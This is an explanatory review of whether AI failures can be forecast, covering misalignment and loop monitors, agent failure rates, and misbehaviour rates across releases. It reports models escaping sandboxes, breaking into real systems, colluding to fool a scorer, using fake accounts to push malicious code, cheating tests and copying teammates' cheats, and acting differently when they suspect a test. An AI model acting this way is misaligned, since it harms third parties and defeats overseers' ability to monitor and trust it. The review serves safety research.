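Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, looked for an internal sign of emergent misalignment. For each of seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking, they gave the original model opposite instructions, such as to be safe or to ignore all safety limits, and used the difference in its internal activity to define a direction. Every ten steps during fine-tuning, they measured how far the model had moved along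 each direction. A statistical model trained on earlier runs used the seven measurements to predict the rate of harmful answers, and an alarm went off when the prediction passed 6 per cent.

It worked very well as a detector. Nghiem and colleagues tried it on 36 new runs with four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). It missed 4 of 217 dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged 5 of 251 safe ones. An alarm based on the training loss missed 47 per cent of the dangerous ones. All five false alarms came in runs that later became dangerous, so they were arguably early warnings.

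The method did much worse at forecasting. In the 24 runs that became dangerous, the alarm came before the harmful behaviour in 4, at the same checkpoint in 16 and after it in 4, so the median lead was zero. Checkpoints were ten steps apart, so a shorter lead wouldn't show up, but it would hardly be useful. Nghiem and colleagues recommend the method as a way to decide, using little compute, when to run a full behavioural test.

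The alarm also needs to be calibrated for the model it monitors. The version that did best on the smaller models missed every dangerous checkpoint on a 14-billion-parameter model it had not been calibrated for, and 16 per cent of them after recalibration. It also failed on models that were already misaligned when monitoring began, even after recalibration.

Turner and colleagues reported in 2025 that the direction of the weight updates turns sharply as misalignment sets in. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), Rao, Gong and colleagues tried to reproduce this by fine-tuning a model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. They saw one sharp turn at about step 200 of the first phase, but it didn't match the rise in harmful answers and didn't recur in the later phases. The direction kept swinging back and forth whether the model was getting better or worse, so someone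 watching for a turn would have had many false alarms.

Rao and colleagues also found that the length of the training answers can create an apparently sudden change. Their misaligned model seemed to recover after only 40 safe examples, and further risky training no longer affected it. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, risky training made the model misaligned again.

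Other internal signs may appear earlier, but they don't give a lead time. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found that a "toxic persona" feature inside a model became more active when as little as 5 per cent of the fine-tuning data was wrong. The comparison is between models trained on different mixtures of data, so it shows that the sign is sensitive, not that it appears early in a training run. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) uses a model's internal activity before fine-tuning to predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions will be afterwards. Such a prediction could help developers reject a risky data set, but it doesn't show when misaligned behaviour will appear.

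The event is also hard to define. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that the measured rate depends on the judge, the cut-off and the test questions, and that a low overall rate can hide large changes in particular behaviours. If Nghiem and colleagues had set the threshold at 3 or 12 per cent instead of 6, many of the onset dates would have changed, and the lead times might have changed too.

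### From small models to large ones

Some evidence suggests that the precursor to induction heads also comes first in larger models. Howe examined saved checkpoints from three families of public language models, the first of which included models with up to 410 million parameters. In all three families, the previous-token head formed before copying. In one family it was present after 1 billion tokens, when the model could not yet copy at all, and copying had appeared by the 21-billion-token checkpoint. But the developers saved checkpoints too far apart to test the 1.19 rule. All five versions of one model also made the jump at the same point, so there was no difference in timing between runs to predict.

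A company training its largest model has usually done only one run with those settings, so it can't measure the ratio across identical models. It also has no blocked runs for measuring false alarms. Howe thinks companies could make blocked runs at any scale, for example by removing the training data that an ability needs. That would be expensive for a large model, and the company would have to know which data to remove.

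The bigger obstacle is that induction heads are unusually well understood. Researchers knew which circuit came first because they had already analyzed finished models. Nobody knows which circuit comes first for breaking into computer networks or deceiving a tester, and there may be no single circuit for either. Barez and colleagues note that nearly all the evidence for internal warning signs is retrospective, since researchers find the sign in a finished model and then look for it in earlier checkpoints. Howe's tests on new runs are an exception, but they cover only one ability in very small models.

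One method doesn't require a known circuit. Barez and colleagues describe work by Snell and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning small models on a task made the ability appear in weaker models than it otherwise would. By measuring how this shift depends on the amount of fine-tuning data, they could predict whether models trained with up to four times as much computing power would have the ability without fine-tuning. This can warn developers before the large run starts, but it doesn't predict the training step at which the ability will appear.

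## Can a running AI model be caught before it fails?

A trained model can also fail while someone is using it, in the middle of an answer or hours into a task. A monitor can judge the answer once it is complete, detect a failure that is under way, or warn of a failure before it starts. Only an early warning leaves time to stop the model before the failure begins, and it is the only one of the three tasks that resembles slope forecasting. De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, argue that the usual way of scoring monitors doesn't distinguish between these tasks.

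### Warnings of a repetition loop

De Negri and colleagues studied a failure with a clear starting point, in which a language model sometimes gets stuck repeating a phrase or pattern until it reaches its length limit. They gave 3,630 prompts to three open models (Apertus, Llama and Mistral, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters) and collected ten answers to each prompt. Another language model marked where each loop began, and people checked the marks in the test data. A loop's start was the first token of the pattern's first appearance, when a reader could not yet know that it would repeat.

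The monitor was a linear probe, a simple formula that converts the model's internal activity into a score at every token. The researchers trained it to give high scores starting 256 tokens before a loop. The alarm went off at the first token whose score passed a threshold. They set this threshold on separate data so that at most 5 per cent of healthy answers would trigger the alarm. The table gives the results for the simplest version of the probe.

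| Model | Answers that looped | Loops caught | Caught before the loop began | Same figure for random alarms | Median first alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | 3.2% | 100% | 66% | 25% | 172 tokens before |
| Llama | 7.8% | 100% | 59% | 34% | 137 tokens before |
| Mistral | 8.6% | 99% | 26% | 17% | 108 tokens after |

A more elaborate probe, which needs a second pass through an adapted copy of the model's lower layers, moved the median alarm on Apertus to 232 tokens before the loop. On Mistral the median alarm still came 44 tokens after the loop began, so the probe detects loops well there but is poor at warning of them early. Simpler rules, which count repeated phrases or measure how confidently the model picks each word, gave early warnings little more often than random alarms did, which makes sense because nothing has repeated until the loop has gone round once.

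How early the warnings came also depended on the kind of prompt. On programming and medical questions from sources left out of the training data, the simple probes for Llama and Mistral still caught almost every loop. But only 20 per cent of the alarms on Llama's loops and 12 per cent of those on Mistral's came before the loop began.

On Apertus and Llama, the share of tokens that the probe flagged rose as the loop approached, which is the nearest thing here to an accelerating precursor. However, that curve averages many answers, so it could rise smoothly even if each answer changed abruptly at a different point. The earthquake rate at Piton de la Fournaise also accelerated on average, but the pattern was hard to see before individual eruptions. Answer length may also explain part of the rise. Loops on these two models usually began later than the point where a healthy answer would have ended,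 so a probe that partly measured length would seem to give early warning. De Negri and colleagues don't try to forecast when a loop will start.

Loops are rare, so many alarms are false even when the monitor works well. Suppose 30 of 1,000 answers loop, and the monitor catches all 30 but also goes off on 5 per cent of the other 970. That gives about 48 false alarms, so 38 per cent of its alarms are true. If two-thirds of the true alarms come before the loop, as on Apertus, only about a quarter of all alarms are early warnings of a real loop. A higher threshold would remove some false alarms, but it would also delay or remove some true ones.

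Warning earlier can make this much worse. De Negri and colleagues describe another loop detector, for models that reason at length, which warned 1,306 to 1,872 tokens ahead but had a false-alarm rate of 24 to 34 per cent. If 3 per cent of answers looped, fewer than one in ten of its alarms would be true.

### Why the usual score hides a late alarm

Researchers usually evaluate such monitors by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen failing answer scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect monitor gives 1. An answer's score is the highest score among its tokens, and in a looping answer that token usually lies deep inside the loop, where the failure is obvious. An alarm that comes far too late therefore counts as much as one that comes in time.

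De Negri and colleagues show that a detector can have a high AUROC without giving any advance warning. Their example is a rule that flags the last token of any answer that reaches the length limit. Every loop runs to the limit, so the rule has an AUROC of about 0.999 on all three models, higher than every probe on Llama and Mistral. However, its median alarm comes about 3,000 to 3,700 tokens after the loop begins.

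Howe made the same kind of mistake in planning to compare signals by rank correlation alone. The same problem has occurred in hospitals. De Negri and colleagues cite a study of the Epic Sepsis Model, software that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its AUROC was 0.87 over all predictions, but 0.62 over those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. It was 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, over predictions made before clinicians had ordered any tests or treatment for sepsis. The software's predictions may have been based partly on clinicians' suspicions.

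For agents, researchers often don't know when the failure began. De Negri and colleagues mention a monitor for agent runs whose false-alarm rate, like theirs, was fixed in advance. Its developers recorded only whether each run failed, so they measured lead time from the alarm to the end of the run. If an agent deletes the wrong files at step 10 and stops at step 50, an alarm at step 30 would count as 20 steps early, even though it came 20 steps after the deletion.

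### Predictions from the prompt alone

Some failures are predictable before the model has written anything. Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, trained probes on a model's internal activity as it finished processing the prompt. The probes predicted whether the model would refuse a request or decline to answer a question, but only when their confidence was high. They made a prediction in 83 per cent of cases on a set of harmful and harmless requests, and in about 15 per cent on a set of questions, some of them unanswerable. Their predictions were right more than 90 per cent of the time.

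They could also predict some failures to follow a required format, but not whether an answer to a multiple-choice question would be wrong. They did worse when the answer was long. This method forecasts whether a failure will happen but not when, and it doesn't require anything to build up first, much like judging a hillside's risk of sliding from the weak clay it is made of.

### A formula for the tipping point

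The physicists Neil Johnson and Frank Yingjie Huo have proposed a formula for predicting when a model will fail. *Jekyll-and-Hyde Tipping Point in an AI's Behavior* (Johnson and Huo, 2025) derives it for a single attention head and concludes that the prompt and the model's training set the tipping point before the answer begins. *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior* (Johnson and Huo, 2026) presents a later version meant to apply to whole models.

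A language model represents text as vectors, which are long lists of numbers. The dot product of two vectors is large when they are long and point in similar directions. With C for the conversation so far, B for typical acceptable content and D for typical unacceptable content, the number of acceptable sentences before the answer tips is roughly:

n = [(C·B − C·D) / (B·D − B·B)] × e^(B·C − B·B)

Suppose someone asks a model whether the Earth is flat. B is then the average of phrases such as "The Earth is round", and D the average of phrases such as "The Earth is flat". As invented values, let C·B and B·B both be 1, C·D be 0.65 and B·D be 1.1. The question favours a round Earth by 0.35, but each sentence about a round Earth adds 0.1 in favour of a flat one, because D is a longer vector than B. The lead shrinks to 0.25, 0.15 and 0.05, then turns negative after the fourth sentence, and the answer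 tips to a flat Earth. The formula gives 3.5, which rounds up to 4.

If the question had favoured a flat Earth, the answer would have been wrong from the start. If B·D had been less than B·B, each sentence about a round Earth would have made another more likely, and the answer would never have switched to a flat Earth.

In this example the lead falls towards zero in equal steps, much as inverse velocity does in Fukuzono's method. So if the formula is right, someone who could measure the lead while the model was writing could predict when it would fail. Johnson and Huo propose using the formula for live warnings, but their main test was much easier to pass than a test of live warnings would be.

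Johnson and Huo tested the formula on seven models, with between 124 million and 12 billion parameters, using three loaded questions: whether the Earth is flat, whether vaccines are dangerous and whether it is fun to hurt people. The formula only had to predict whether unacceptable content would come immediately or after a delay. It was right in 19 of the 21 cases, which they compare with the 50 per cent expected from a coin toss.

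A coin flip is too weak a baseline, because most of these answers went wrong immediately. *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* (Johnson and Huo, 2026) reports that in an earlier test on six of the seven models, the formula was right in 16 of 18 cases, while always guessing "immediate" would have been right in 13. A method no more accurate than that guess would still get 16 or more right about 9 per cent of the time. The prediction also uses the first token of the model's answer, so an immediate failure may already have begun when the forecast is made. Only five of the 18 cases were anything other than immediate, which is too few to test whether the formula can predict how many sentences come before a failure. The formula also handles negation poorly, because "The Earth is not flat" and "The Earth is flat" have similar averaged vectors.

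Johnson and Huo's largest test used 207,443 chatbot replies from conversations with 19 people who reported psychological harm. They say a formula they posted eleven months before the release of these data implied that earlier unacceptable content would matter more than conversation length. In the test, the share of earlier content that was unacceptable was the strongest predictor of an unacceptable reply, with an odds ratio of 4.7. Unacceptable content in the user's last message had an odds ratio of 2.7, and conversation length made no clear difference.

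Johnson and Huo acknowledge that this test used labels attached to the messages, not the vectors in the formula. The same pattern could also have other causes. For instance, a person with a persistent delusion may keep bringing it up, and a chatbot trained to be agreeable may keep going along with it. All 19 people had come to harm, so the data can't show how often similar conversations ended well.

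Johnson told the science website FirstPrinciples, "We're not saying this explains everything about these models". Other researchers don't appear to have published a test of the formula yet. A convincing test would use the formula to predict the number of acceptable sentences in advance, on new prompts, and include many answers that never go wrong.

### Do agents fail at a constant rate?

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, uses METR's time-horizon data to suggest that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, where a task's length is the time a person would need to do it. The agent's success rate then halves each time the task gets longer by a fixed amount, called the half-life. If the half-life is one hour, the agent completes half of one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and 80 per cent of 19-minute tasks. One possible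 reason is that a long task is a chain of small steps, and failing any one of them can fail the whole task.

If an agent's failure rate is constant, the time it has already worked doesn't indicate whether failure is near. An agent that has got through the first 50 minutes is as likely to get through the next hour as it was to get through its first. A slope in tertiary creep, by contrast, accumulates damage and has less time left every day. A constant rate rules out only elapsed time as a precursor, so some other measurement, such as the activity inside the model, might still distinguish a run that is about to fail from one that isn't.

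A constant failure rate fitted the data only roughly. It implies an 80 per cent horizon about a third as long as the 50 per cent horizon, but METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports one between a sixth and a quarter as long. Ord gave up the constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), after another researcher fitted a curve that lets the rate change. In that fit, the failure rate falls by about a quarter each time an agent gets twice as far into a task, and by about a third for people. A falling rate would make late failures less likely, which is the opposite of what accumulating damage would do.

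The data can't show this, however, because they compare different tasks. Suppose half of all tasks carry a 1 per cent risk of failure per minute and half carry 10 per cent, and neither risk changes. The average risk starts at 5.5 per cent. After 30 minutes almost all the runs on the hard tasks have failed, so the average risk among the runs still going has fallen to about 1.5 per cent, even though the risk on each task is the same as before. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025, and Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that curves like METR's are compatible with failure rates that fall, stay constant or rise during a task.

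Running an agent on the same task more than once helps separate differences between tasks from changes in the failure rate during a task. Suppose an agent succeeds at half of all one-hour tasks. Two runs of the same task will both succeed a quarter of the time if each run is a coin toss, but half of the time if the agent always solves half of the tasks and never solves the others. When Zhao used this kind of information, nine of the ten leading models in METR's newer data seemed to have a failure rate that rises as the task goes on. When Zhao kept only tasks whose length METR had measured with real people, none of the ten clearly showed this rise.

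This reanalysis also assumes that the first hour of a ten-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao tested that assumption on a simpler problem, a chain of sums in which each answer feeds into the next. A small reasoning model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain had 24 steps, but in 573 of 800 when the same chain continued to 48. Most of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. A second model showed a larger drop on longer chains, so the assumption failed for both.

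The same experiments do show risk rising within a run. If the second half of the 48-step chains had been no riskier than the first, the share of runs that were correct to the end would have been at least about 50 percentage points higher. The later steps weren't harder in themselves. When Zhao gave the model steps 25 to 48 as a new task, starting from the correct value, its error rate fell to that of a short chain.

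When the failure rate rises as a run goes on, the number of steps completed helps predict when runs in general become risky. Someone could respond by checking the work and restarting every 24 steps. But the step count doesn't identify which run is about to fail.

The pattern may also differ from model to model. Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, ran 84,540 trials of a game based on the marshmallow test, in which children can eat one sweet now or wait for two. At each of 20 steps, the model could wait or take the smaller reward and end the game. About 6 per cent of the runs ended at the first step, and these made up over a third of all failures. For some models the risk of failure then stayed nearly flat, while others had an early spike or two peaks.

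Bogdanov and colleagues also studied what the models wrote just before giving in. Temptation was the most common reason given in early failures, while texts from later failures more often mentioned tiredness or a weighing of costs and benefits. Even among late failures, fewer than 3 per cent of the texts argued both for waiting and for eating, so an alarm based on such mixed arguments would miss nearly all failures. They analysed only texts from runs that failed, so their results can't show how often the same words appear in runs that carry on.

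### Drift in long conversations

Some measurements change gradually over a conversation. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracks how far a model's internal activity is from its usual character as a helpful assistant. In three open models, the activity often moved further from that character during conversations about philosophy or therapy, though in some it was already some distance away at the start. It generally stayed stable during conversations about coding, and in some writing sessions it began far away and then moved back.

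A model can gradually lose or distort information from earlier in a conversation. *Drift No More?* (2025) argues that this drift should settle at a stable level instead of growing without limit. If so, a monitor that extrapolated from the first few turns would forecast failures that never came, as happened with the landslide at La Clapière.

Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025), in *Time-To-Inconsistency*, measured what comes before an actual failure. They took questions that nine models had answered correctly and followed each with up to eight messages designed to change the model's answer, such as misleading claims or appeals to experts. They counted the first wrong answer as the failure. An abrupt change of content from one message to the next sharply raised the risk of failure, while a large total change over the conversation went with a lower risk. Li and colleagues suggest that models adapt,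 but part of the lower risk may arise simply because the total keeps growing for as long as the model answers correctly.

An abrupt message is more like a cloudburst than creep, since it comes from outside and could arrive at any turn. Even so, Li and colleagues report that a simple monitor could flag most failing conversations several turns before the first wrong answer, with a modest number of false alerts. Their best models correctly ordered conversations by when they failed about 87 per cent of the time. But the inputs included which model was answering and the question's difficulty. A monitor can rank conversations well just because some models fail sooner than others, in which case much of its warning would be available before the first hostile message.

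## Do misbehaviour rates across AI releases and deployments give warning?

Li and colleagues' conversation monitor may have worked partly because some models give in sooner than others. Models also differ in how often they misbehave, for example by cheating on a task or escaping the environment their developer confined them to. A developer can test each new model and plot the rates in order of release. If the rates rose along a regular curve, the developer could forecast when they would pass a limit, such as one run in ten.

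### Rates from one release to the next

Anthropic deliberately weakened a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment for testing a model, and counted how often its models used credentials or files from outside it. Claude Mythos 5 did so in 39 per cent of scenarios, Claude Opus 5.5 in 3.3 per cent and Claude Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 per cent, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Kovacs (2026) reports the same improvement in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*.

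The drop is welcome but of little use for forecasting. The rate fell about twelvefold between the first two models. If it had fallen twelvefold again, Mythos 5.2's rate would have been 0.3 per cent, about a tenth of what Anthropic measured.

Rising rates can be just as misleading. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether models would continue a sabotage attempt. Claude Opus 4.6 actively continued it 3 per cent of the time, Sonnet 4.6 4 per cent and Mythos Preview 7 per cent. If we plot the inverse of these rates, as a slope engineer would, a straight line fitted to them reaches zero less than two models later. But the other model in the comparison, Opus 4.7, never continued the sabotage.

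Such jumps are possible because developers retrain their models between readings, changing the training examples and the behaviour they reward, often because the last test went badly. It is as if engineers rebuilt a slope with different rock after each survey, so that its past movement no longer helped predict its future movement. A new model may inherit a fault from the last one, or retraining may have removed it.

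Misbehaviour rates could still show a trend across releases if something common to all developers pushed them in one direction. Greater capability is the obvious candidate, since a more capable model can find more ways to cheat. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* tested this by asking models to find a hidden string of characters by hacking a simulated system within set rules. Every model sometimes tried to break the rules, but the rate showed no clear trend with capability. AISI concluded that the details of a model's training strongly affect how often it cheats.

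### One model, several rates

In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan published a comparison of how often 20 models cheat. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test, which has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. In one case, an agent meant to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8 per cent of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, in 62.8 per cent.

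With a spread that wide, the choice of models can create almost any trend. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives 18.6 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen and 8.0 per cent for Gemini 4 Neon, with dates six days apart. These are different models, so the gap of nearly 11 points should not be read as a fall within a week. A chart may also count one model twice if it plots both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards, as Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains.

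Misbehaviour rates also depend on the choice of test, and no single rate could summarise the results for Opus 5.5. It left its sandbox in 3.3 per cent of scenarios. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that it cheated in 4.1 per cent of Gray Swan's runs. But Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that, as an agent without the usual extra safeguards, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. In long conversations it did better than its predecessor on biological weapons and worse on surveillance and influence operations.

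Published rates differ widely even for one kind of cheating on one benchmark. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) compares three audits of Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark. The US standards agency NIST found cheating in 0.3 per cent of its logs, while a second study and Kouremetis found it in 3.4 and 37.1 per cent of successful runs, respectively. Part of the gap arises because the audits use different denominators. As a share of all runs, Kouremetis's figure would be about 15 per cent. The audits also differ in how they detect cheating, and NIST warns that its figures show what its current tool detects, which may not be everything a model does.

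Kouremetis also told the models not to cheat, in increasingly strong terms. The cheating rate dropped from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent, though the instructions made four of the 22 models cheat more. Changing the wording of a test can therefore cut the measured cheating rate about fourfold without any retraining.

### From a small test to a large deployment

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast misbehaviour without comparing releases. A developer might test a model with a thousand requests and then release it to people who send billions, so a failure too rare to appear in the test could still appear in use.

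Their method relies on the fact that a model's answers are partly random. A request that the model nearly always refuses may still get a harmful answer once in a million tries. Jones and colleagues estimate this chance for every request in the test, even when no harmful answer has appeared. They then look only at the ten riskiest requests and measure how quickly the risk rises towards the top of the list. If p is the chance of a bad answer from the riskiest of n requests, the pattern they extend is:

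ln(1/p) = C / n^k

C and k are constants fitted to the test results. Each tenfold increase in the number of requests multiplies ln(1/p) by the same fraction. The table shows an invented example in which the first two rows come from a test of 1,000 requests and the last two are forecasts.

| Number of requests | ln(1/p) | Chance of a bad answer from the riskiest request |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
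| 1,000 | 9.2 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | about 1 in 60 |

As with inverse velocity, the forecaster transforms the data until they lie on a straight line and then extends the line. But ln(1/p) never reaches zero, however many requests there are, so the developer has to choose the level of risk that counts as failure, as mine engineers do when a slope's movement grows exponentially.

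The total risk can also be high when no single request is very risky. If each of a million requests has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one such answer is 63 per cent.

To check the method, Jones and colleagues generated up to 100,000 requests for dangerous information on each of 19 subjects. They made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 requests and compared them with the riskiest request in separate sets of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk 72 per cent of the time, but some were so far off that the average error was a factor of about 50. Forecasts that are too low are the dangerous ones, because they make a model look safer than it is. The method's forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the requests in the sample.

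They also tested whether some system prompts, the standing instructions that set a model up for a particular job, would lead the model to seek power or resist shutdown. In the most useful cases, where no prompt in the small sample made the bad choice more likely than not, the forecast of the highest probability was off by 0.14 on average, compared with 0.18 for the simpler method. The gain is modest, and the model's answers to multiple-choice questions may not reflect how it would act.

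These forecasts predict how often something will happen, so a developer can turn one into a date only if they know the traffic. At 1,000 requests a day, a model receives its 100,000th request on day 100. At a million a day, that takes less than two and a half hours.

The method also assumes that people will send the same mixture of requests as in the test. Attackers adapt to the model they face, and users find new uses for it, so the true risk could be higher than the forecast. Jones and colleagues did not test the method beyond a thousandfold increase in requests, because generating billions of them would cost too much. They suggest using it during deployment to estimate how much longer a model can run at low risk. Live data would let a developer correct the forecast as usage changed, but retraining the model would mean starting again.

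### Cheating that spreads between agents

The fibre bundle collapsed because every break increased the load on the remaining fibres. Misbehaviour could reinforce itself in a similar way if one agent's cheating made others more likely to cheat. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this with 17 experiments on coding agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade tricks to get past the test and required agents to report any task they could not complete.

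Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, which cheated 7 per cent of the time when working alone. In teams, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' work. When the record listed a teammate's cheat as accepted, 94 per cent of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting the cheat reduced the spread but did not stop it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. Claude Opus 5.5 was an exception. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

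Vaid then built networks of 256 agents, each able to see the latest work of six neighbours. Vaid planted one agent that cheated in every round and 64 that were always honest. When the honest agents stayed silent, the share of the other agents that cheated rose every round, from 11 per cent to 30 per cent three rounds later. Overall, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest.

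That contrast overstates how much of the cheating was copied. Agents with cheating neighbours were also more likely to be in later rounds and in networks where cheating was common for other reasons. In the first of those rounds, 11 per cent of the 191 unplanted agents cheated, which is about 21 agents. The planted cheater had only six neighbours, so most of the 21 can't have copied it. Vaid found one other cause in a separate experiment, where 14 per cent of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the test. The evidence that cheating spreads is still strong, because Vaid controlled what each agent saw in the team experiments.

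It is much less clear that the spread would accelerate towards a date. In the fibre bundle, late breaks did more damage than early ones, but with these agents the first cheat had the largest effect. For GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, one accepted cheat in the record raised cheating from 9 to 86 per cent, and two more raised it only to 94. If every agent reacts this way, cheating should grow roughly exponentially while it is rare (an α of about 1), then level off as fewer honest agents remain.

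The network results cover too few rounds to settle this. An exponential curve from 11 to 30 per cent would pass 100 per cent four rounds later, which is impossible. A curve that levels off could pass through the same two points and reach about 69 per cent by then.

A time series would support a forecast of runaway growth only if it showed that each cheating agent led to more new cheating as cheating became more common. Researchers would need to keep the model and tasks the same, and record how many agents saw a cheat as well as how many copied one. They would also need networks in which cheating appeared and died out. Vaid has something close to this. On a second programming problem, none of the 3,055 agents in the network experiment cheated, so a planted cheater isn't enough to start the process. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the cheating rate on the first problem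 was 12 per cent after three rounds instead of 30 per cent.

### Incidents on real systems

In the summer of 2026, several organisations disclosed that models under test had acted on real systems belonging to other people. OpenAI reported first, on 21 July, that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In response, Anthropic searched its own records and published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* on 30 July. In August, AISI reported an incident from its own testing, and in September, Anthropic described a fourth case.

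By date of disclosure, the number of incidents rises from none to six in seven weeks. But the last incident disclosed happened in January, months before OpenAI's. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the first search covered about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model did) but left out some that it should have included. After finding the January case, the company searched 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

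The apparent rate depends almost entirely on the search. Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is one in 47,000, whereas four in 481 million is one in 120 million. The second figure is especially misleading, because an initial scan found possible signs of internet access in only 9.2 million of the 481 million. A better denominator would be the number of runs in which a model had internet access that its testers didn't know about.

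These incidents came through three different openings, and closing one would not have closed the others. They resemble rockfalls from separate cliffs more than from one slope that is starting to give way. Anthropic's four cases came from tests built by a single outside partner. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it. That looks like one fault that occurred four times, and correcting the configuration should stop it. OpenAI's models exploited an unknown software flaw to get out. AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access to match the tools a real attacker would have.

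The incidents are more alike in the models' behaviour than in the openings, since in each case a model went further than its testers intended. This suggests that current models are prone to such actions, which is a reason to expect more incidents wherever somebody leaves an opening. It doesn't show that the tendency is growing.

The Hugging Face attack had a precursor. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had found a way to exchange messages. They worked together on ways to fool the program that scored their test, and 700 of them took part in the attack that grew out of that work. The period under review began on 26 June to include earlier activity, and the incident began with runs launched on 7 July, so someone may have had up to 11 days to notice that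 the agents were in contact.

However, people identified this activity as a precursor only after the attack. To judge how good a warning it was, we would need to know how often agents make unauthorised contact without anything worse following. A developer can act on such contact without that figure, because isolated agents shouldn't be exchanging messages at all. Similarly, OceanGate didn't need a failure date to see that Titan's hull had changed.

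Future counts will be no easier to interpret. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its riskiest tests and restricted internet access before resuming. With fewer chances to reach real systems, its agents should cause fewer incidents even if the models behave as before. Elsewhere, companies may run more agents, which would raise the count. Disclosures can also change an official assessment when the model hasn't changed for the worse. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 raised the company's estimate of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing the recent disclosures.

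### Models that suspect a test

All of these rates are harder to trust if a model behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports this suspicion in 1 to 2 per cent of cases with Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6 per cent with some later experimental models. Covert harmful behaviour became more common when researchers reduced the suspicion and rarer when they increased it. By December 2026, in one AISI evaluation, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test in 96 per cent of cases, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

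The measured misbehaviour rate could fall from one model to the next because the newer model suspects more of the tests, even if it is just as dangerous when it doesn't suspect one. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 per cent of cases when it suspects a test and in 20 per cent when it doesn't. If it suspects half of the tests, the measured rate is 10.5 per cent. If the next model has the same two rates but suspects 96 per cent of the tests, the measured rate falls to about 1.8 per cent.

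These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones for Mythos 5.2. A model that considers the possibility of a test may also dismiss it, or behave the same way regardless. So the 96 per cent figure doesn't show that the fall in sandbox violations from 39 to 3.1 per cent is an illusion, but better training isn't the only possible explanation for it. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic says the model's suspicion makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

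In AISI's incident, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested. Although they had access to the same models, they disagree about whether newer models did better because of improved training or because they recognised the evaluation.

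A model that suspects it is being tested isn't always more careful. If it wrongly believes nothing is at stake, it may take risks it would otherwise avoid. In Anthropic's four incidents, Claude broke into real systems after being told that its surroundings were simulated. A measured misbehaviour rate could therefore be too high or too low, depending on what the model thinks its testers want.

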